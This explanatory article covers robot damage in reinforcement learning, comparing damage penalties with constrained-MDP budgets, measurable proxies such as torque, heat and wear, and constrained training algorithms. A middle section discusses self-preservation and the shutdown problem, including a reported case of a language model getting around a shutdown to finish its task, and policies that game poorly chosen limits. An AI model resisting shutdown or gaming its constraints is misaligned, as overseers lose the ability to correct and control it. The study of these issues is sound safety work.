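# Robot damage as a hard constraint in reinforcement learning

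## Robot damage, penalties and constraints

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise later scores. A robot that learns this way can break itself, since some of the actions it tries will be bad. Engineers handle this danger in two broad ways. They can deduct points when the robot is damaged, or they can leave damage out of the score and set a hard constraint, which is a limit that is supposed to hold however many points a breach would earn.

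Raibo, a four-legged robot at the South Korean university KAIST, has twelve motorised joints. A hard landing can overload a knee motor, one leg can hit another, and a fall can slam the trunk into the ground. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained Raibo to walk in a physics simulator, so falls during training did no damage. They then tested it on a hiking route and on slippery slopes, where it could be badly damaged.

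Training in simulation removes only part of the risk of damaging the robot. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, list joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet among the problems that unconstrained learned controllers still have on real robots. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, that when a robot learns on real hardware, the training trials are also hazardous.

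### Reward, policy and return

Raibo's controller reads the state, s, a hundred times a second. The state consists mainly of the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, and the walking speed the operator has requested. The controller then outputs an action, a, which is a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A simpler and much faster controller converts these targets into motor torques. The policy, π, is the learned rule that maps states to actions, and in Raibo it is a neural network.

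During training, a program computes a reward, R, after every step. Kim and colleagues built theirs from three terms, which charge the robot for missing the requested speed, for using torque, and for changing its commands abruptly. The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here t is the step number, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward more the later it comes. E is the average over the random starting position, the terrain, and the random variation that the policy adds to its actions to discover better ones.

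Discounting reduces the weight of damage that appears later. If γ is 0.99 and the policy runs at 100 time steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value, and one five seconds away for less than 1 percent. A fall that ends the walk in the next half second therefore weighs heavily in J(π), but a gearbox that will wear out in three months because of how the robot lands today has effectively no weight. If the engineer wants the policy to spare the gearbox, a penalty or constraint has to represent the wear as it happens.

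### A price on damage

The obvious way to represent it is a damage penalty:

reward = task reward − w × damage

To penalize damage, the engineer picks a measure of harm and a fixed weight w, the number of points deducted from the reward per unit of harm. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a typical case, in which a two-legged player lost reward in proportion to the torque at its knees, because gaits that hit the ground hard can damage a physical robot. The same total reward included a term for scoring a goal, with a weight of 1,000.

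Combining task reward and damage in one sum allows a policy to trade one for the other. If damage has a weight w of 5 and a hard landing counts as one unit of damage, the best policy lands hard whenever doing so gains more than 5 points of reward. Raising w increases the gain needed to justify a hard landing but never forbids one. If w is very large, the robot may learn to stand still, since that causes no damage.

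Penalties of this kind have a precedent in biological pain. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, recall that the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* felt almost no bodily pain and so failed to protect themselves. A character in the play, Dr. Gall, therefore proposed giving them pain. Engineers today mostly use the term artificial nociception, which means detecting and encoding stimulation that could do damage, and do not claim that the robot feels anything. Babayeva and colleagues used a commercial robot arm covered in pressure-sensitive pads. In the graded version of its reflex, the arm does not react to pressure changes below 6 hectopascals, and the withdrawal grows with pressure until it is complete at 20 hectopascals.

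That reflex is programmed in advance, but pain can also drive learning. A graded pain signal can warn the robot before anything breaks, and it requires no model of the machine. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach for targets. A nociceptive signal switched on in the outermost tenth of each joint's range and peaked at the mechanical stop. Networks received this signal as a deduction from reward, as an extra input to the policy, as both, or not at all. The deduction slowed learning by about 44 percent compared with reward alone, even though its maximum was 0.1 and the reward for reaching the target was 10. Networks that received the signal only as an input had the lowest average error, about 31 percent below reward alone, but the difference was not statistically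 significant (p = 0.15). One small simulated arm is limited evidence about pain in general, but the experiment does show that sensing harm and being penalized for it are separate design choices. The same signal could also be used to enforce a limit.

### A budget for damage

The standard way to write such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Next to the reward, the training program keeps a second running number, the cost C, which counts or measures breaches of a damage limit. The learner then has to

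maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of cost under the policy π, computed just as J(π) is with C in place of R, and d is the budget. A robot with several damage limits has a cost and a budget for each.

For torque on Raibo, the cost C at each step is the fraction of the robot's twelve joints whose torque lies outside the range in the motor's specification. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 0.025. Dividing that average by 1 − γ converts it to a budget d for the discounted sum, so with γ at 0.99, d = 2.5.

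Twelve joints at a hundred steps a second produce 1,200 readings, so an allowance of 2.5 percent permits 30 out-of-range readings every second. Kim and colleagues note that an allowance of zero would mean complete avoidance, but that a policy with randomness in it can hardly meet one, so they chose a small number. The constraint in a CMDP is hard in the sense that no amount of task reward raises the allowance, but it does not guarantee that any particular step will be safe.

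It differs from a penalty in another way. Once J_C(π) is below d, the problem as defined gives no credit for pushing it lower, whereas a penalty pays for every further reduction. (Training methods blur this somewhat. Many of them enforce the budget through a multiplier, a weight on cost that the learner adjusts as it goes.)

Engineers like constraints partly because limits are easier to choose than penalty weights. Kim and colleagues compared the two on a simulated legged robot that had to trot forward without bumping its body on the ground or letting its feet slide. With penalties, they tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 before the body contact stopped. They tried the same three weights for sliding, but the largest spoiled the walking, cutting the reward for speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so they lowered it to 1,000. The robot trotted acceptably after nine rounds of training. With constraints,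 it needed three rounds, one for each limit, and the final speed reward was slightly better, at 0.92 against 0.87. This is a toy problem chosen by advocates of constraints, who also picked workable limits at the first attempt. Still, they give a good reason for preferring limits, which is that a limit on sliding can be set in metres per second, while a penalty weight has no physical unit.

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, reaches a similar view by starting from pain. His main subject is a simulated floor layer whose knee wears out with work, and he writes the problem both ways. In the penalty form, the worker's score is earnings minus w times the damage felt. In the constraint form, the worker earns as much as possible while keeping felt damage under a ceiling. Maass grants that the weight w could carry the same information. He uses the ceiling because he can derive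 it from published figures on the stress at which the joint begins to fail, whereas somebody would have to make up w. Similarly, a motor's data sheet gives a torque limit but not the number of points a newton-metre is worth. How often the robot may exceed that limit (0.025 in Raibo's case) is still a judgement.

A safety filter can also enforce a limit from outside the policy. It checks each command before it reaches the motors and may change it, ideally only as much as the limit requires. Safety layers and shields are two kinds of filter, and either can protect a robot whose policy has learned nothing about damage.

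### What "self-preservation" can mean

A damage penalty makes the robot's own condition part of what it learns to optimise. This raises the question of whether the penalty gives the robot a goal of self-preservation, and whether a constraint avoids doing so by leaving damage out of the reward. "Self-preservation" can mean several things that would look alike to an observer who saw, for example, Raibo walk up to a wet staircase and stop.

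A robot may avoid damage because a broken robot earns less reward. This is instrumental self-protection, and it can arise even when the reward has no damage term. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that collects one point per step has about 100 points of discounted return ahead of it, and it loses them if a fall ends the run. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you are dead." *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites an example from video games, in which agents trained to seek novelty avoided dying because death sent them back to the start, which had become too familiar to earn them any reward.

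The strength and even the direction of this incentive depend on the reward. Kim and colleagues' three reward terms are all zero or negative, so if a fall ended the run without further penalty, a robot trained on those terms alone would do best to fall over immediately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a similar result, a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It shows that, under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown depending on which outcome it prefers. Thorstad adds that survival can serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, so one can't infer what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and their weights.

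Raibo may instead have stopped because its designers reward it for staying intact, through a damage penalty or a bonus for every time step it spends upright, whether or not staying intact helps it walk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how a small reward for a means can lead an agent to abandon the end. Its example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount, say 20, after which the agent returns to waiting. If the agent gets out of the waiting state on one try in a hundred, going for the goal every time earns about 0.19 points per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 1, the agent maximizes its reward by staying there for good, earning 1 point per step while its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible. This failure requires a goal that the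 agent can reach only rarely and a means that it can hold on to. A robot that has to cross a building to deliver one parcel might meet these conditions, but a robot that earns reward with every stride does not obviously meet them.

Alternatively, training may have left Raibo with a self-preservation objective, a learned goal of staying intact or operational that the policy pursues even where neither the task nor the limits call for it. Learned goals do drift from the reward in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that needed keys to open chests trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected as many keys as it could. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a case closer to self-protection, in which agents collected apples and avoided monsters on a grid, and one trained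 agent picked up more shields and fewer apples than another. Neither experiment involved a robot or a damage cost, so they show that such drift is possible, but not how likely it is in a walking robot.

### An intact body and a running machine

Avoiding physical damage is different from avoiding shutdown. Writers on AI risk tend to conflate the two, because the systems they have in mind often have no body. Thorstad, for instance, treats avoiding shutdown as a special case of self-preservation. He describes the shutdown problem as that of designing agents that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

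A system can get around a shutdown without caring about itself. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examines a reported case in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so, and traces the behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish the assigned task. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority.

A robot may have to give up its task to protect its body. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, sort contacts with a robot arm into four classes of pain. With no pain, the arm holds its position. In light or moderate pain, it draws back and returns later. In severe pain, when the arm may already be damaged, the motors only offset gravity and damp the motion, so that the arm does not make the damage worse.

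For a walking robot, avoiding damage and avoiding shutdown can briefly coincide. Raibo would collapse if someone cut its power in mid-stride, so a policy that protects the body has some incentive to delay shutdown until the robot has lain down. After that, shutdown can't make the robot fall, and with its motors off it exceeds no torque limit. Whether its total damage cost stays at zero depends on what the engineers chose to count. Kim and colleagues also count a breach whenever the trunk touches the ground or the centre of mass sinks too low, so a robot resting on its belly would breach those limits at every step. Lying there also forfeits the task reward and any bonus for each upright step.

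## Turning damage into measurable limits

The cost in a CMDP has to be a number that the training program can compute at every step. Robots have no sensor that measures damage directly, so engineers choose quantities they can measure or simulate, such as torque, contact force and temperature, and set a limit on each. Most of these quantities are only proxies for actual damage, such as a stripped gear, and every proxy misses some kinds of damage.

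### Joint limits

The easiest limits to find are in the robot's description file, which lists its parts and joints and is usually written in a format called URDF. For a hinge joint, the file gives the lowest and highest angle, the maximum speed and the maximum torque, which URDF calls effort. The format's reference page, *&lt;Joint&gt; element*, has an example with a range of −2.2 to 0.7 radians, a maximum speed of 1 radian per second and a maximum effort of 30 newton-metres. It also sets soft limits at −2.0 and 0.5 radians, where a safety controller starts to hold the joint back before it reaches the end of its range. Kim and colleagues took the speed and torque limits for all their robots automatically from files like this.

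These limits measure harm only indirectly. An angle limit marks the end of a joint's travel, but a joint can reach its mechanical stop slowly without harm, while hitting it at full speed may break the joint. A speed limit is an indirect guard against overdriving the motor. Torque is more closely tied to harm, because too much of it breaks gear teeth, but a single number only roughly describes what a gear can take. Harmonic Drive's *Reducer Catalog* lists four torque limits for each strain wave gear, a compact gear that works by flexing a thin cup. For one size-20 gear with a ratio of 100, the limits are 28 newton-metres for rated torque, 34 for average torque, 57 for repeated peaks and 76 for a momentary peak. If an engineer enters 76 in the description file, a policy can load the gear with 70 newton-metres at every stride without a breach, even though that exceeds the limit for repeated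 peaks. Entering 28 would rule out short, harmless bursts of higher torque.

Sometimes the file can't supply the needed limit. According to ROS's *joint_limits_interface Documentation* (ROS is a widely used collection of robot software), programs can load position, speed and effort limits from a URDF file, but acceleration and jerk limits have to come from elsewhere. In a forum thread, *Calculating Effort Limit for Motoman MS210*, someone writing a description file for an industrial arm had found the joint ranges and speeds on the manufacturer's website but could not work out the effort limits. The reply was that nobody outside the company could, because the calculation needs unpublished motor data.

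Robot software can also enforce an effort limit by overwriting any command that exceeds it. If a controller commands 40 newton-metres at the example joint, the software reduces the command to 30. This limits the torque the motor applies, but in a hard landing the ground pushes back through the leg and can load the gear beyond the commanded torque. A torque cost can therefore catch bad landings only if it uses the load on the joint, measured or simulated.

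### Contacts and impacts

Kim and colleagues set the cost for body contact to 1 at any step when a part other than a foot touches the ground or two parts of the robot collide, and to 0 otherwise. This is easy to compute in a simulator but doesn't measure severity, so a shin that brushes a stair counts as much as a trunk that slams into it.

Force is a better proxy for damage. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with a limit of 50 newtons on the contact force at each foot. It also limited each joint to a torque of 3 newton-metres and a speed of 16 radians per second, and prohibited collisions of the knees or base.

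Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting not only the size of a force but also how fast it changes and its impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A blow of 200 newtons lasting 5 milliseconds has the same impulse as a push of 10 newtons lasting 100 milliseconds, but the blow is much more likely to crack something. Short blows are also easy to miss. Solo-12's policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds, so a program that checked the force only once per command could overlook a 5-millisecond blow.

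### Motor heat

Heat builds up over many steps, none of which is harmful alone. The Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, shuts down when any of its motors reaches about 86 °C. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 walk at 1 metre per second with 5 kilograms on its back. With an ordinary learned policy, it overheated after 19 minutes. The main source of heat grows with the square of torque, so doubling a joint's torque produces about four times as much heat. A motor can therefore overheat even if its torque stays within the limit at every step.

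Motor temperature is closely related to damage, and the robot can measure it directly. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) explains that an overheating motor first triggers protective measures, and that sustained overheating may then damage the hardware. But temperature changes too slowly for a policy to learn much from it. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by about half a degree over 20 seconds, though the eventual rise would be about 20 degrees. Training episodes last only seconds, so the policy never experiences the consequences of a gait that overheats the motors.

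One remedy is to limit how fast the motor warms up. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, used the condition

−Ṫ + γ_T (T_max − T) ≥ 0

where T is the motor's temperature, Ṫ is its rate of change, T_max is 60 °C, and γ_T is a positive constant. A cool motor may warm quickly, but a motor at 60 °C may not warm at all. With a 3-kilogram load, their robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty. Without the temperature term, it overheated in about 7.

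Ségas and colleagues instead predicted the temperature at which each motor would settle if the robot kept walking the same way. Their thermal model has one node for each of the twelve motors and one for the body, and it needs only torques and joint speeds averaged over about a second. The prediction changes as soon as the gait does, so the learner can use it to identify gaits that make the motors hot. With the same 5-kilogram load, the robot then walked for 174 minutes until its battery ran out, and the hottest motor was still 14 °C below the shutdown temperature.

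Both groups used these numbers as penalties in the reward. Either number could serve equally well as a cost with a limit.

### Slow wear

Wear is the hardest kind of damage to measure, because a gear that has used up half its life may work as well as a new one. Engineers estimate it from the loads a part has carried. The usual formula is Miner's rule:

life used = Σ nᵢ / Nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of load cycles the part has undergone at load level i, and Nᵢ is the number it would survive at that level alone. The rule predicts failure when the sum reaches 1. Suppose a knee gear would survive a million light landings or ten thousand heavy ones. Each heavy landing then uses a ten-thousandth of the gear's life, as much as a hundred light ones. Real loads are irregular, so engineers first split the load record into cycles using rainflow counting. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025), which uses a tool's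 expected lifespan to guide reinforcement learning, cites work on both the rule and rainflow counting.

The estimate can go directly into a cost function. If the gear has to last 2,000 hours, it can use at most 1/2,000 of its life per hour on average, or one 360-millionth per step at 50 steps a second. The result is only as accurate as the values of Nᵢ, and Miner's rule ignores the order of the loads, which can matter in practice.

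A robot with several worn joints also needs a rule for combining their wear into one measure. *RUL-Aware RRT* (2026), which plans motions for a six-joint arm, tracks the remaining useful life of every joint and reports both the total and the minimum. If five joints have 10,000 hours left and one has 200, the total is 50,200 hours, but the arm will need a repair after 200.

### Counting breaches or averaging a quantity

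Once engineers have a quantity, they can write its limit in two ways, which Kim and colleagues call probabilistic and average constraints. A probabilistic constraint counts breaches. Its cost is an indicator, which takes only two values:

C = 0 if the step is within the desired range, and 1 if not

Prob(breach) = E[C] ≤ D

The threshold D, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of steps that may breach the limit. For example, Raibo's torque cost is the fraction of joints whose torque is out of range.

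An average constraint uses the physical quantity itself:

C = f(s, a, s′)

E[f(s, a, s′)] ≤ D

Here f might be the speed at which a foot slides along the ground, and D has the same units as f.

Kim and colleagues use the probabilistic form for conditions that should hold at every step, such as joint limits and body contact. They use the average form for things that can't be avoided entirely. A foot on wet rock will slide a little, so they limit the average sliding speed to 0.2 metres per second for their four-legged robots. The average form can also set a minimum if the sign is reversed. To make Raibo lift its feet at least 7 centimetres, they require the negative of the foot height to average no more than −0.07 metres.

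Whether to limit an average or count breaches depends mostly on whether the damage accumulates. Averages suit heat and wear. Ségas and colleagues calculate that a motor warms so slowly that fluctuations faster than once a second shrink by a factor of more than 2,000 by the time they reach its temperature, so the average of squared torque is nearly all that matters. For impacts, an engineer needs to count breaches, because averaging over a thousand soft landings can hide one that breaks a leg.

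Averaging over joints can hide damage too. Raibo's torque threshold of 0.025 applies to the average over its joints, so one knee could be out of range 30 percent of the time if the other eleven joints never were. Setting a separate limit for every joint prevents this. Chane-Sane and colleagues did not group their constraints, which left them with more than 60.

### How strict is the limit?

Suppose a robot receives 50 commands a second, or 180,000 an hour, and its torque limit has a threshold D of 0.01. The policy may breach the limit on 1% of commands, or 1,800 times an hour. With γ at 0.99, the discounted budget d = D / (1 − γ) is 1. This γ gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, or two seconds, so a budget of 1 allows roughly one breach every two seconds.

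A policy can stay within this budget and still destroy a gearbox. If one torque spike an hour is enough to strip the gear, a policy that produces one has a breach rate of 1 in 180,000, which is 1,800 times lower than the limit. The discounted sum has the same problem. A breach at step t adds γᵗ, which is at most 1, so a policy could wreck the gear on the first step of every run and still meet a budget of 1 if it had no further breaches. If the program also ends the run when the robot breaks, later breaches can't add to the sum.

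In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by Raibo, Kim and colleagues measured a torque cost of 0.002, far below the threshold. At a hundred readings a second from each of twelve joints, that is still around 3,600 readings out of range. Whether any of them did harm depends on how far out of range they were, which an indicator cost does not record. An engineer could therefore add a second constraint at a higher torque, with a much smaller threshold. For the size-20 gear, that might mean allowing 1 percent of steps above 57 newton-metres but almost none above 76.

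A budget on expected cost also lets periods without breaches offset periods with many. A policy could stay within the limit for 59 minutes and 24 seconds, then breach it at every command for 36 seconds, and the count for the hour would still be 1,800. Runs can offset each other in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long run spent entirely in breach has a cost of 100, so one such run and 99 clean ones have an average cost of exactly 1.

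A limit that applies to each step separately rules out these trades. Chane-Sane and colleagues prefer such a limit to a budget and aim to avoid breaches at every time step. However, they relax this aim in their mathematics to a small probability of breach, averaged over the steps the policy visits, which is close to Kim and colleagues' probabilistic constraint. Even a strict cap of 1 percent on the chance of a breach at each step would not prevent breaches in the long run. If the steps were independent, a robot at that cap would have a more than 99 percent chance of at least one breach within ten seconds.

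To protect a part that a single breach can destroy, the engineer has to bound the chance of any breach over a whole run. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the main options. If c is the cost at each step and B is the allowance for a run, they are

- an expectation constraint, E[Σ c] ≤ B
- a chance constraint, P[Σ c > B] ≤ δ
- an almost-sure constraint, P[Σ c ≤ B] = 1

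He adds an "anytime" version of each, which has to hold at every point in the run, not only at the end. This matters for costs that can go down again. For example, a motor that reached 100 °C and cooled before the end of the run has still overheated.

With B set to 0 and δ to 0.01, a chance constraint allows a breach in at most one hour-long run out of a hundred. If steps are independent, this requires a breach rate of about 1 in 18 million commands, compared with the 1 in 100 that D = 0.01 permits. Over a thousand hours of work, a robot could have about ten hours with a breach. Only an almost-sure constraint with B = 0 requires zero breaches with probability 1. No policy can satisfy such a constraint if a strong enough kick or a bad enough fall is possible, so any guarantee of zero breaches has to assume a bound on the disturbances the robot can face.

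Stricter limits are also harder to compute with. McMahan notes that standard methods find the best policy efficiently when the constraints are on expected cost and the policy may choose actions at random. With other types of constraint, even finding a policy that meets them can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. His own algorithm avoids this difficulty by letting the cost exceed the allowance by a small margin. That may be acceptable for a torque limit with some reserve, but not for one set exactly where the gear fails. This difference in difficulty is one good reason so much work on robots uses expected-cost budgets, even though they protect poorly against rare disasters.

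### Limits that go wrong

A limit on the wrong quantity can leave the damage in place or make it worse. Limiting total energy use may not protect the Go2, which shuts down when its hottest motor overheats, because a gait can be efficient overall while it overloads one joint. Penalizing differences between joints can also fail, since, as Ségas and colleagues point out, a policy can reduce the differences by heating up the cool motors. Their thermal model includes cooling from the air that flows past a moving robot. If the model used the robot's actual speed, a policy could lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than requested, so they used the commanded speed during training.

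Limits can also be so tight that no policy can meet them. For example, a 30-kilogram four-legged robot would breach Solo-12's limit of 50 newtons per foot just by standing still, because its weight of about 294 newtons puts an average of more than 73 newtons on each foot. The engineer may mistake the resulting violations for a failure of the training algorithm.

Limits that a trained policy could meet may still be too strict early in training. When Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced all of Solo-12's limits at full strength from the start, the robot earned zero reward. An untrained robot always breaches some limit, so it never got far enough to learn to walk.

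A limit that suits one terrain can be wrong for another. To produce a tidy walking style, the same group limited the tilt of Solo-12's body to 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and set other rules. When these rules applied everywhere, the real robot got over only 34 percent of the obstacles in a course of stairs, a slope and a platform. When they applied only on flat ground, it got over 79 percent. A tilt limit meant to prevent damage would cause the same problem, because a robot can't climb a high platform with a level body.

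### Simulating damage directly

An engineer can avoid some of this guesswork by having the simulator estimate the damage. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) introduces an add-on for two household-robot simulators that gives the robot and every object a health score, which starts at 100 and can fall to 0. An object's score is the lowest score among its parts. The add-on computes damage from contact forces in both simulators, but from extreme temperatures and spilled liquid in only one.

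For contact forces, the damage at each step is

damage = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, as in a collision, and F⊥ is the rest of the contact force, as in steady squeezing. E is the load the part can bear without damage, Λ sets how fast damage accumulates above that load, and α and β weight the two kinds of force. The user chooses E, Λ, α and β for each object. For a plate, α is 1, E is 50 and Λ is 10, so a knock of 60 newtons removes all 100 points of health in one step.

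The simulator models only some kinds of harm to the robot. With the published settings for the robot (α = 0.01, β = 1, E = 70 and Λ = 0.2), a steady squeeze of 100 newtons removes 6 health points per step and would destroy the part in 17 steps. A pure collision does no damage until the force exceeds 7,000 newtons. The robot also loses health when its temperature rises above 40 °C or when enough liquid touches it. The damage model doesn't include joint torque, motor heat or gear wear, so it would leave out most of the harm that concerns builders of walking robots.

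In the simulator's best-known training result, a robot arm starts out holding a plate above a counter and has to put it down on a target. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on task reward alone, which increased as the plate got closer to the target. That policy learned to drop the plate and completed the task safely almost 0 percent of the time. A second policy, trained with a damage penalty of weight 2, put the plate down gently and succeeded safely more than 80 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a damage signal can change what a policy learns, but the damage it prevented was mainly to the plate rather than the robot.

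Other tasks come closer to setting damage limits for the robot. In one, an arm wipes a counter and could damage itself by pressing too hard. A policy trained to imitate both careful and careless human demonstrations finished wiping in every run but stayed safe in only 35 percent of them. In another, NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model GR00T had to light a fire, which could burn the robot. It completed the task in 60 percent of attempts, but never without damage.

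Balaji and colleagues used damage as a penalty in all their reinforcement learning runs. They also write out a constrained version, which limits the total health that the robot and the objects may lose to damage in an episode, but they report no training with it. On a real arm, they had no health score, so they judged safety by watching for toppled bottles and spilled water, which could not reveal wear inside the arm's joints.

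## Training a policy in simulation under damage limits

Once every damage limit has a cost and a budget, a learning algorithm must find a policy that earns reward within those budgets. Engineers usually run this search in a physics simulator, where thousands of copies of the robot can run at once and falls damage no hardware. After each batch of simulated runs, the program estimates the return J(π) and the cost J_C(π) from the results, then adjusts the policy's neural network slightly. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network only to raise J(π). Algorithms for CMDPs also take J_C(π) into account, and they differ from one another in how they use it.

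### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method folds the budget into a single score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a number that can't go below zero. If λ never changed, this would be an ordinary damage penalty with weight λ, because the constant λd has no effect on which policy scores best. But λ does change. The program alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and updating the multiplier:

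λ ← max(0, λ + β (J_C(π) − d))

Here β is a small step size. If an early policy has a torque cost of 40 against Raibo's budget of 2.5, and β is 0.01, each update adds 0.375 to λ. After ten updates at that cost, each unit of torque cost deducts 3.75 points. λ keeps growing until the policy comes under budget, then shrinks, falling to zero if the limit no longer matters. If training settles at a positive λ, the policy uses exactly its budget, and λ is the penalty weight the engineer would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

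Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, used the method to counter learned controllers' tendency to switch rapidly between full force in opposite directions, which is hard on joints. They reversed the usual problem by requiring a minimum task reward and minimising the control effort. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot and a real Sawyer arm. Early in training, the policy can't yet do the task, so λ may grow very large and make learning unstable. They therefore divided the whole score by λ + 1, which keeps it bounded. To enforce a limit at each moment and not only on average, they also trained a network to supply a separate multiplier for each state.

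A plain multiplier also tends to overshoot. Each update adds the current excess damage to λ, so λ keeps rising until damage falls to the limit. λ is then at its peak, so the policy keeps reducing damage well below the limit and gives up reward to do so. λ then falls, reaching its lowest value just as damage rises back to the limit, and the policy exceeds the limit again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. In one of their simulated tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They added a term proportional to the current excess, which acts at once, and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The oscillations died down and breaches became much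 rarer. Proofs that the plain method eventually converges give little assurance about breaches during training because, as Stooke and colleagues note, they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many over-budget policies.

### Limiting each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a different approach, designed to keep every intermediate policy within its limits or close to them. Data from the current policy can predict the reward and cost of a new one if the two behave similarly. The algorithm, CPO, therefore considers only updates that keep the new policy's action probabilities within a distance δ of the old ones, a range known as the trust region. Among the updates whose predicted cost is within the budget, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward.

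The prediction can be wrong, but Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the damage:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that acting once under the new policy, in any state, changes the expected cost. The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 × ε. An ε of only 0.01 raises Raibo's torque budget from 2.5 to a guaranteed ceiling of 16.5. At an ε of 0.07, the ceiling passes 100, which is the highest torque cost that any policy could have, so the guarantee is empty. In practice, CPO kept simulated robots much closer to their limits than this worst case suggests.

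CPO has had less influence on legged robots, largely because it requires more computation. Kim and colleagues, who had eleven constraints, measured the time CPO needs for each update and found that it grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

### A barrier just inside the limit

Kim and colleagues instead adapted interior-point policy optimisation, or IPO, which adds a logarithm for every constraint to the return:

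maximise J(π) + Σₖ log(dₖ − J_Cₖ(π)) / t

The subscript k numbers the constraints. The quantity inside the logarithm is the margin, the part of the budget the policy has not used. As the margin shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no finite reward can offset the penalty for using up the budget.

As cost rises, the logarithm lowers the score at a rate of 1/(t × margin) per unit of cost, where the margin is the budget the policy has left. If t is 100, that rate is 0.005 with 2 units left, 0.1 with 0.1 units left, and 1 with 0.01 left. Kim and colleagues' program rescales the cost estimates first, so its numbers differ. The barrier therefore resembles a penalty whose weight is negligible far inside the limit and grows steeply near it. The constant t sets how close to the limit the steep part begins.

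This formula has no value for a policy that is over budget, because a negative number has no real logarithm. An untrained robot flails and falls, so it starts out over budget on several limits at once. Kim and colleagues solved this with a threshold that moves. Before update number i, they set each limit to

dₖⁱ = max(dₖ, J_Cₖ(πᵢ) + α dₖ)

With α at 0.02 and a true budget of 2.5, the temporary limit is 0.05 above the policy's current cost. A policy with a cost of 40 gets a limit of 40.05, which places it just inside the barrier, on the steep part, so the barrier strongly pushes the next update towards a lower cost. If the cost drops to 39, the limit drops to 39.05. Once the cost is below 2.45, the true budget applies. The temporary limit can also rise. If an update raised the cost from 39 to 41, the next limit would be 41.05, so the barrier pushes the policy towards its budget but doesn't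 prevent earlier reductions from being reversed.

The results depend somewhat on α and t. When Kim and colleagues made α or t ten times larger, the trained policy's unwanted body motion averaged 0.44 and 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. When they made t ten times smaller, the policy met every limit by a wide margin but followed speed commands less well. They kept t = 100 and α = 0.02 for every robot.

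They also tried a simpler alternative, P3O, which applies a fixed-weight penalty only to the part of the cost that exceeds the budget, so it gives the policy no incentive to stay below the budget by a margin. The P3O policy ended up exactly at four of its limits, including the one on joint angles, while the barrier policy stayed below all of them and earned slightly more reward.

### Six quadrupeds and a biped

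Kim and colleagues trained controllers for the biped Atlas and six four-legged robots, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. The table gives the simulated costs after 1.6 billion time steps for the four limits most closely related to damage. Each limit was 0.025.

| Robot | Joint angle | Joint speed | Torque | Body contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raibo | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Hound | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
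| Go1 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Mini-cheetah | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
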